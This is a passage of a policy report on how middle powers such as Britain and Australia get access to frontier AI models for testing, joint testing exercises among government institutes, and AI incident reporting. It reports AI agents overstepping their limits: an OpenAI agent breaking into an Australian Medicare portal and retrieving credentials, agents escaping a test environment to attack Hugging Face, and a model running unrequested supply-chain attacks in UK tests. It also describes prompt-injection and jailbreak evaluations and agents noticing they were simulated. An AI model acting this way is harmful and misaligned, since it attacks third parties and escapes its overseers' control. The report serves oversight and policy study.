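The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. It also claimed the right to go first "because they're American companies", which the official called "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

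The security reason is a serious one, because a model that can find unknown flaws in government software gives whoever holds it an advantage until someone fixes them. But this justifies only a limited delay, and it applies to Britain too, since British ministries run much of the same software and their defenders also need time. It is also unclear why the British tests had to wait for the American ones to finish, since UK AISI could examine a model while American agencies repaired their systems.

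The claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with what happened before June. Anthropic said that the US government and UK AISI both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and did not suggest that one had to wait for the other. The policy may have been new, or US officials may have let UK AISI start early as long as US tests were under way.

Allies objected less loudly than they had in June. British officials played down the effect on the institute and stressed how closely the two countries were working, though the government's statement included one mild rebuke, that "these risks do not stop at national borders". Britain had reason to be restrained, because a public quarrel would have drawn attention to the institute's dependence on Washington while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York promoting it as a leader in AI safety. Burnham had also met Trump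 two days before the story broke. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, had made a more general complaint in July, when he told Axios that strategic partners should help to set such controls instead of having them "imposed".

### How much two cases can show

| | June | September–October |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Export-control order with penalties | Request |
| Developers | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
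| What people lost | Use of two models | Testing before release |
| Who lost it | Every user, including Americans | UK AISI |
| Reported duration | 18 days | 17 to 40 days |

The two episodes show that one government can cut several ties at once, even when it has signed none of them. Lutnick's letter went to one company and cut off its users in every country. The September request covered two of the four developers with which UK AISI had testing or research agreements. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, with its own memorandum on AI testing and a shared intelligence partnership, but neither protected it. This is the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman describe, though in September the government apparently achieved it by asking.

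Britain still had access to some frontier models. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, before its release and published results. The test is limited evidence of continued access, because de Zoete mentioned it before Politico's story and it may have taken place before the request. American agencies may also have finished with Astra already, in which case the British test would have complied with the policy. Still, the institute had access to one leading model in the same month that it did not get another. The request did not name Google either, and the institute was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon in October.

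The quick reversals are harder to interpret. One reading is that such restrictions hurt the United States too much to sustain. The June cut-off also hurt Americans, who lost the models along with everyone else, and about 80 security specialists wrote to the administration asking for the models to be restored. This domestic pressure may have helped foreign users more than anything their governments said at Evian. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. After the order, law firms advised companies to consider nationality checks. With those in place, the next order could leave American customers untouched, and foreign users would then have fewer allies in the United States.

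The September reversal counts somewhat against this worry, because the administration appears to have backed down even though no American customer had lost anything. It is unclear why it did so. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written after the first episode, called the American approach "volatile", which seems a fair description of both episodes. With policy this unpredictable, a partner can't safely count on the next restriction being reversed, and Britain has not made public any new right to access gained from either episode.

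Two cases are also too few to estimate how often access will fail. Both involved Anthropic and happened within four months of each other, under one administration. They don't show how Google or Microsoft would react to a similar request, or that agreements among smaller states would have helped. Canada and Singapore had no substitute for Fable 5 to offer Britain in June. In September, a partner institute that still had early access to Mythos 5.1 might have told UK AISI what it found, but only if the developer's terms allowed it.

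The lengths of the two interruptions are not really comparable either. A company that loses a model for 18 days can then resume using it. An institute that misses a model before its release can still test it later, but by then the public may have it, and any warning comes too late to influence the launch. Within three weeks of Mythos 5.1, the same two developers had released three more models. At that pace, even a 17-day delay can take up the whole period in which a tester's findings could have changed a release.

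## Joint testing exercises: can institutes work together without the hub?

An international network of government testers from ten jurisdictions has published reports on three joint exercises since 2024. The United States helped to lead the first, had at most a small part in the second and was absent from the third, so the other members can evidently test together without American testers. But none of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model, the kind UK AISI lost in September 2026.

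### How the network changed

In September 2024 the US government announced that it would host a meeting of AI safety institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Participants promised to share research findings, results from their own evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate" (Thurnherr, 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*), so each institute could still decide what to withhold.

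A year later the members dropped the word "safety" from their network's name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported a "re-focus" on developing testing methods.

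The United States is still a member, and its methods still reach the other members. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST adds that the members' early consensus on automated testing reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on an earlier NIST publication, according to the AI Security Institute.

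### The three exercises

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each member did in the published exercises. They had found no later exercise by October 2026.

| | First (pilot) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
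| Subject | Maths, reading, 14 languages | Safeguards in 10 languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in 9 languages; hacking |
| Models in the main tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for the language tests | Unnamed: one closed, the others open |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Members that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |
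| American role | Joint lead | Comments on the hacking results | None |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, held in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably already too easy for models at the time. This mattered little, because the aim was to learn how to test together.

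One benchmark consisted of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US. The teams then shared their code and logs and found two causes for the gap: they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer from its text in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

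Another benchmark tested reading, and included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would invent something. The institutes scored it with the F1 measure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that are correct, and *R* is the share of words in the correct answer that the model gives. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model replies "Marie Curie in 1903", *P* is 0.5, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.67. Extra words lower the score, which is one reason precise instructions can raise it.

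The same model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The gap between the UK and US scores came from the testers' choices. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two had kept theirs basic. If a hub passes on a score without the method, its partners cannot tell whether one model is more capable than another or was just tested with more effort.

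### Ten languages

For the second exercise, Singapore's institute tested whether two open-weight models would refuse harmful requests in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers at the institutes checked its grades (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

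On average, the human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest.

The judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. Most often, they disagreed when a model gave a warning followed by harmful details, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge passed the answer, but the human reviewer failed it because it appeared to help.

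Canada's institute found a different problem while working on Cantonese. One prompt involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so under Canadian law the prompt no longer tested what its designers intended. A central tester could easily miss this. An institute whose country has no frontier developer can therefore still offer its partners knowledge they lack, such as familiarity with a language or local law.

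The results are only indicative because they rest on a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. The UK led a separate set of hacking tests. Vij and colleagues do not list the United States among the participants, although Adan and colleagues say, on weak evidence, that it commented on the analysis of those tests.

### Agents that use tools

The third exercise concerned agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The network published it in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking. (The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)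 also names Japan as a leader.)

Some of Singapore's tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one agent passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent.

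These figures don't measure safety alone. Agents often failed at harmless tasks for technical reasons (about 30 per cent of the time in English), and the scoring for some tasks counted this as a failure. A few agents' outputs also referred to being in a simulation, so these agents might have behaved differently with real tools. The two judge models did worse than the single judge in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent.

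In the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 puzzles and ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while rewording the agent's instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped, and results became no more certain after about five attempts. If this holds for other models, an institute with little computing power could run half as many attempts and get results that are almost as certain.

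This part of the exercise had no American testers, but it used American work. Seah and colleagues note that the institutes ran CAISI's version of one of the two benchmarks. CAISI had published the code, so the institutes did not need CAISI to take part.

### Singapore and Britain at the centre

The network largely replaced one centre with another. Singapore and the UK led all three exercises, and Adan and colleagues found that lead institutes also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Singapore has only two of the nine bilateral ties between governments, yet in the second and third exercises its institute gave most members the answers they reviewed.

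More members learned to run tests themselves. Three ran models in the first exercise and six in the third. South Korea tried models of different sizes, and France wrote alternative instructions for the judge. But there is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

Kenya's part grew from reviewing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own guides. Adan and colleagues call this "extractive collaboration", in which one side supplies labour or ideas and the other controls the infrastructure. The label seems harsh for an exercise that credited Kenyan staff as co-authors. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya may have chosen its role, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. Canada's similar position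 suggests that national income does not fully explain this division of roles.

The arrangement has a practical drawback. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the tool that made them. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member.

### What Inspect and Moonshot make possible

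UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are software tools for running tests. A tester loads the questions and chooses the settings, and the software sends each question to a model, records the answer and calculates a score. Institutes that use the same software can exchange a test as a file. They could then find the causes of differences like those in the pilot by comparing their records line by line.

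Singapore put the second exercise's questions and measures on Moonshot, which is open source, so a country outside the network could repeat the tests. For the third exercise, UK AISI suggested code that translates each model provider's format for messages and tool use into Inspect's. The same test can then run on models from different companies.

This could make it much easier for institutes to work together without the hub. If Britain and Japan each had access to the same closed model, they could run identical tests and compare the results without sending each other the model. Whatever software they used, they would still need the developer's permission to exchange their findings.

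Sharing one tool can also make errors harder to notice. In the pilot, the institutes noticed the problem with Singapore's score because the other two got different results. If all three had started with Singapore's settings, they would probably have agreed on a figure near 90 per cent and seen no reason to look further. Thurnherr makes a similar point about research "monoculture", in which institutes that avoid all duplication may stop catching each other's mistakes.

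### What the UK and US could hold back

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. Meanwhile, the wider network was working with Llama, which anyone could download. Singapore helped to lead the network's pilot but had no part in the pre-deployment tests.

The two institutes had better access because of their voluntary arrangements with the developers. Thurnherr also attributes this access to their location in the same jurisdictions as frontier companies, and adds that the British institute had unusual capacity and experience. These models are now long out of date, but the 2024 division in access still matters because the two institutes could decide how much the other members learned.

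Thurnherr proposed that an institute make that decision by first asking whether a piece of information is useful to share, then whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. The answers sort information into three groups.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
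| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts, results of pre-deployment tests once the model is out |
| Withhold from the network for now | Results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

The main reasons for withholding are to keep developers' trust and prevent leaks. A company that can refuse access may do so if its secrets reach nine other governments. If each of nine partner institutes had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17 per cent.

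Tests of a model's knowledge of weapons are themselves sensitive, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that joint work on them could expose national-security information to the partner. The paper is about cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China, so its argument is weaker for Canada or Japan. Still, according to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute has argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold the most dangerous test questions and jailbreaks. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of the training data for developers' next models, where they would spoil the test.

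These are good reasons to withhold a dangerous recipe or a company's code, but they are less convincing for a short warning that a forthcoming model can break into a common type of server. Such a warning could reveal little about how the model works. Thurnherr acknowledges that the level of detail matters for results after release, and the same could be true before release.

The proposal would also preserve the hub. Under it, the UK and US might share the most sensitive information bilaterally with trusted allies, so the network would get the methods while selected partners got the early results. The scheme was tentative and dates from a time when both institutes had privileged access. The events of September 2026 showed that Britain can lose its early access too. It would then need a partner willing to share the information that institutes would withhold from the network under this scheme.

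### Testing what anyone can download

Open-weight models offer institutes the simplest way to work without the hub, because testing them requires no agreement. An institute can keep its copy even if the developer or the developer's government later objects. It can also examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to remove its refusals, producing the kind of unguarded version that developers supply to CAISI.

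Running a large model is still expensive. Storing the 405 billion numbers in Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes each takes 810 gigabytes of memory, and answering questions takes more. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute had a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing resources of its own. For such a country, an agreement to share computing power might be worth more than another agreement to share best practice.

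UK AISI estimated in 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. On that estimate, a tester who downloaded the best open model in November 2026 would see roughly what closed models could do between April and July. Testing the open model helps a government prepare its defences, because criminals can download it too. But an institute with access to the latest closed model gets several months' notice of what open models are likely to do next.

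The estimate doesn't cover biology, persuasion or an agent's tendency to deceive its users, where the gap may be wider or narrower. Developers may also stop publishing their best open models. And testers can't learn about the filters and monitoring that a company places around a closed model by studying an open one. For example, studying Kimi K2.7 would have taught them little about Fable 5's safeguards.

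### What a harder exercise would involve

There is good evidence that institutes can work together on testing methods. Institutes on several continents agreed on tests, divided the work, found errors in each other's results and carried on after the United States stopped taking part. States would need these skills before they could recognise each other's results.

The exercises were a much weaker test of cooperation on access. The named models were all open-weight, so no developer could refuse to supply them and the institutes had few company secrets to protect. The third exercise also included a closed model, but Seah and colleagues neither name it nor describe any special arrangement with its developer.

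A harder exercise would have two institutes outside the United States test the same unreleased model and exchange their findings before its launch. The developer would have to agree, and after September 2026 it would probably consult Washington first. The institutes could rehearse everything except the developer's consent now, using an open model. They would treat the model as secret, limit who saw the results and agree how quickly one would have to warn the other.

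## Incident reports: how information has travelled between companies and states

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of it from an email 83 days later. Australia has agreements on sharing information about AI risks with Britain, Canada and Anthropic, but it is not known to have received a warning through any of them. The route the news took is unusually well documented because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages in parliament.

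### The Medicare breach

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read internal files and wrote some of its own, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

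| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am (still 18 June in San Francisco) | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cyber staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
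| 17 September | The agency briefs its minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without informing the government. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

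The warning was still inaccurate after the extra month. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. A briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and gave a fuller account, in which the model had retrieved credentials. An early warning marked as provisional would have served the agency better, and Kwon told the inquiry that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

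OpenAI had sent the email to an address for members of the public who find security flaws. That is a normal way for a researcher to report a weakness, but OpenAI's own agent had exploited this one. Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian side was also slow. Nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours, the agency rated the incident as low impact, and the portal stayed online for more than five days after the warning.

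Higher-level contact did not help either. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is not known whether Altman had heard of the breach by then.

### Why Australia's agreements did not help

Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last official bodies to find out. On 19 September one of the minister's staff suggested telling the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute is Britain's partner in the two countries' agreement on AI security, which made it the obvious channel for warning Britain, but for those nine days it had no information to pass on.

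Under the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, cooperation may similarly include exchanging information on risks, tools and evaluations. But Britain or Canada could have warned Australia only if they had known about the breach first, and nothing in the public record suggests they did. (The Canadian memorandum adds a tenth pair to the nine pairs of governments counted earlier, and lowers that network's centralisation from 0.48 to 0.45.)

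An agreement with the developer would have been more useful, because OpenAI was the party that knew about the breach. Australia's federal agreement is with Anthropic, and OpenAI has no known equivalent. OpenAI did sign a memorandum with the state of South Australia in August, the same month its security team documented the breach. techAU's *South Australia just inked a historic AI deal with OpenAI* describes plans for training, research and AI in public services, with stronger cyber defences among the aims. OpenAI's review found activity at two federal bodies and at agencies of New South Wales and Victoria, so even a duty to report incidents to South Australia would not have required OpenAI to warn the governments concerned.

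A federal memorandum might have given OpenAI a named official to call instead of a public mailbox. It would probably have done less to shorten the month's delay, because OpenAI was waiting for its own investigation and voluntary agreements seldom set deadlines.

### Two other routes

The Hugging Face breach became public in the opposite order, with the victim disclosing it before the developer knew that it was responsible. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). No agreement with a government is known to have played a part.

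That disclosure also helped Australia, because it led OpenAI to review its earlier training and evaluation runs, and the review found the Medicare breach. But when OpenAI and two outside groups published their reports on Hugging Face on 26 August, as Fortune reported, the company had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and Australia did not learn of it for another two weeks.

In the third case, a government body, UK AISI, found the behaviour through its own testing. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target relies on) without being asked to, against targets outside its task. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government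 tests* (September 2026). The attacks were simulated, so there was no victim to warn.

This is the only one of the three cases in which a testing arrangement produced the information. The institute published it on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. It may have told OpenAI or other governments sooner, but any such exchange has stayed private.

All such comparisons are unreliable because some exchanges are private. These cases are known because a company, a victim or a tester published something. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, and an incident that nobody notices leaves no record. A successful private warning from one institute to another also goes uncounted. The public record may therefore understate both how often agents break into other people's systems and how often agreements help.

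OpenAI's involvement in all three cases is weak evidence that its agents behave worse than other companies'. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that this review went back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched thoroughly, and outsiders have few ways to check for unreported incidents.

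The search has also made OpenAI a hub for incident information. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Unless it tells them about one another, each knows only about its own incident, and only OpenAI can see the pattern. In the connections model, OpenAI would then be a hub that passes nothing on, and an affected government would have to find the other organisations itself.

### The reporting channels announced since

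Several governments have announced or proposed ways of reporting AI incidents since the summer. The European Union already had a legal duty.

| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | Other affected states | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | The two governments, to each other | None known | No known provision | Announced September 2026 |
| US task force's demand | Developers; recipient not known | None known | No known provision | Announced 9 October 2026 |
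| British duty | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Under consideration in October 2026 |
| Australian duty | Frontier AI companies, to the Australian government | "Rapidly", with no period set | No provision announced | Proposed 10 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No duty to tell states outside the EU | In force |

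The EU's rules are the most precise. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The accompanying code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets deadlines for the first report that depend on the harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

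Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had to report a breach like the Medicare one by about 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email. But the rule might not have applied, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, the agent took no medical records, and it ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A reporting deadline also would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach, which would have required better monitoring.

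Australia's plans respond to the Medicare case. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review led by the prime minister's department, which had looked at reporting thresholds and the duties of AI companies during an incident, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. It then proposed a regulator with "significant penalties" to enforce rapid notification. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the announcement gives no start date and does not define which companies or models the rules would cover. The review only recommends that officials consider time-bound reporting and creates no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). For now, Australia depends on companies to report incidents voluntarily. OpenAI has promised to notify affected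 parties immediately in future and supports mandatory reporting.

Britain has gone less far. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would consider legislating to require reports of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In the United States, President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, The Straits Times reported. If the demand has legal force, the American government could be the first to hear of most incidents, since most leading developers are American. A foreign victim would benefit only if American officials passed the report on.

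The channel between the United States and China has a narrower purpose. The US government announced it on 25 September, together with a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the company was American and the victim Australian.

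It is also unclear who would answer a call on either side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the announcement, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the bodies that understand frontier models best have little power to act, while those with power often cannot evaluate the models. It attributes the failure of an earlier dialogue between American and Chinese officials, who met in Geneva in May 2024, partly to this gap. Diplomats and security generalists ran the meetings, which did not continue after the change of US administration.

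### Why a hub might keep a warning to itself

A government that hears of an incident first has several reasons to stay quiet. The Australian documents show one of them influencing a country that was itself the victim. The ministerial briefing called the incident "classified" and noted the media interest in AI security. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He had a practical reason, because his team was still checking what the agent had done. A hub that learned of the breach through its own classified testing would have even more to protect.

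Liability discourages companies from reporting. Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the government is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct. A prompt and detailed report could then become evidence against the company that sent it. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. But Piper Alderman found nothing in the announcement about limited-use protection, which would restrict how a regulator may use the information in a report.

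The diplomatic reason applies most strongly to the United States. CAISI's tasks include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. If it had known about the Medicare breach in August, warning Australia would have protected an ally's systems but also given that ally a strong argument for regulating American companies. Australia proposed such regulation within two months of the prime minister's announcement. There is no evidence that CAISI knew, but a partner that relies on it for warnings should allow for this conflict of interest.

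Sharing everything at once would also be dangerous. OpenAI's email described how its model had made the server carry out instructions, and the portal stayed online for another five days. If the email had gone to ten governments, a leak from any of them could have shown an attacker how to get in. This danger has grown as attackers have become faster. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

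Most of this conflict disappears if the warning and the technical details are sent separately. The owner of a system needs the details immediately, while other governments can wait for them until the owner has fixed the flaw. Those governments could still have learned in August that research agents that failed to find a figure were trying to get past the access controls on public statistics sites. This warning would not have exposed any particular server, and Canada could have acted on it by checking its own portals, without waiting for the details to arrive through Five Eyes.

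## Ways to connect smaller states: precedents and current proposals

Such a warning needs a channel between smaller states, and few exist. Current proposals give a smaller state four ways to improve its position: bargain alone for access, join a coalition, help build a shared model, or push for an institution under the United Nations. A government can pursue more than one, but they compete for the same officials and money, and some would use up goodwill in Washington that the others need. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise treats sharing sovereignty with other states and aligning with a superpower as separate strategies.

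### Bargaining alone for access

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht makes the best case for bargaining. He expects small differences in AI capability to matter a great deal in trade, public administration and above all defence, because attackers will have models that are stolen or almost as capable as the leading ones. Smaller states can't build leading models because the United States and China are too far ahead in data centres, chips and capital. He therefore argues that each government should negotiate long-term agreements with several developers, setting terms for its ministries and the country's companies.

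These agreements would have to deal with three dangers. A supplier may raise its prices, so buyers should use software that lets them replace one model with another. It may ration computing power during a shortage, which would do less harm to a country that buys from data centres in several places. Or it may cut a country off altogether. Leicht sees no complete protection against that, but a government can keep secure data centres for defence work and hold a weaker model from an allied country, such as one of Mistral's, in reserve.

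A state that bargains alone can start at once and ask for exactly what it needs. But a contract with a developer doesn't bind the developer's government, as the June order showed. Leicht regards a total cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporter's credibility. The June order covered two models and lasted less than three weeks, so it probably damaged Washington's credibility far less than the cut-off he had in mind would. In May, before the order, the Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How told parliament not to assume "that we will always have early access to every frontier model", according to ORF Middle East.

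ORF Middle East advises buyers to make sure they can leave a supplier, and cheap open-weight models make that easier. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. But open-weight models come without their training data and may contain hidden flaws, so a buyer who switches to one still depends on its developer.

### Forming a coalition

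A group of states can bargain with assets that no member has alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American technology companies depend on lithography machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. It proposes that members pool whatever needs scale, including computing power and testing, and commit to buying from each other, while each keeps control over how it uses AI. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold chip equipment, because that would invite the confrontation members want to avoid.

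Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small groups built around complementary strengths. Members would need only "functional equivalence", meaning their rules could differ as long as they led to equally secure and accountable results. Liu's own example also shows how leverage can weaken. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers.

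Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, held a meeting on AI safety with G20 ministers on 18 September 2026, and four days later he talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Nobody had launched the board by then. Prime Minister Carney had suggested using the Financial Stability Board as a template. It monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them.

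Neither meeting was a coalition of smaller states, since the United States belongs to both groups and China to the G20. Canada has also been reluctant to claim leadership. When reporters asked Solomon about it, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's AI safety research (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In June Carney had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, 2026). But at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, American officials and AI executives urged other countries to minimise new regulation (Hemmadi, *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*, 2026).

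The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, is the closest to a working coalition so far, because companies joined as well as governments. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that they also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats in one public repository, and to improve early warnings of serious incidents.

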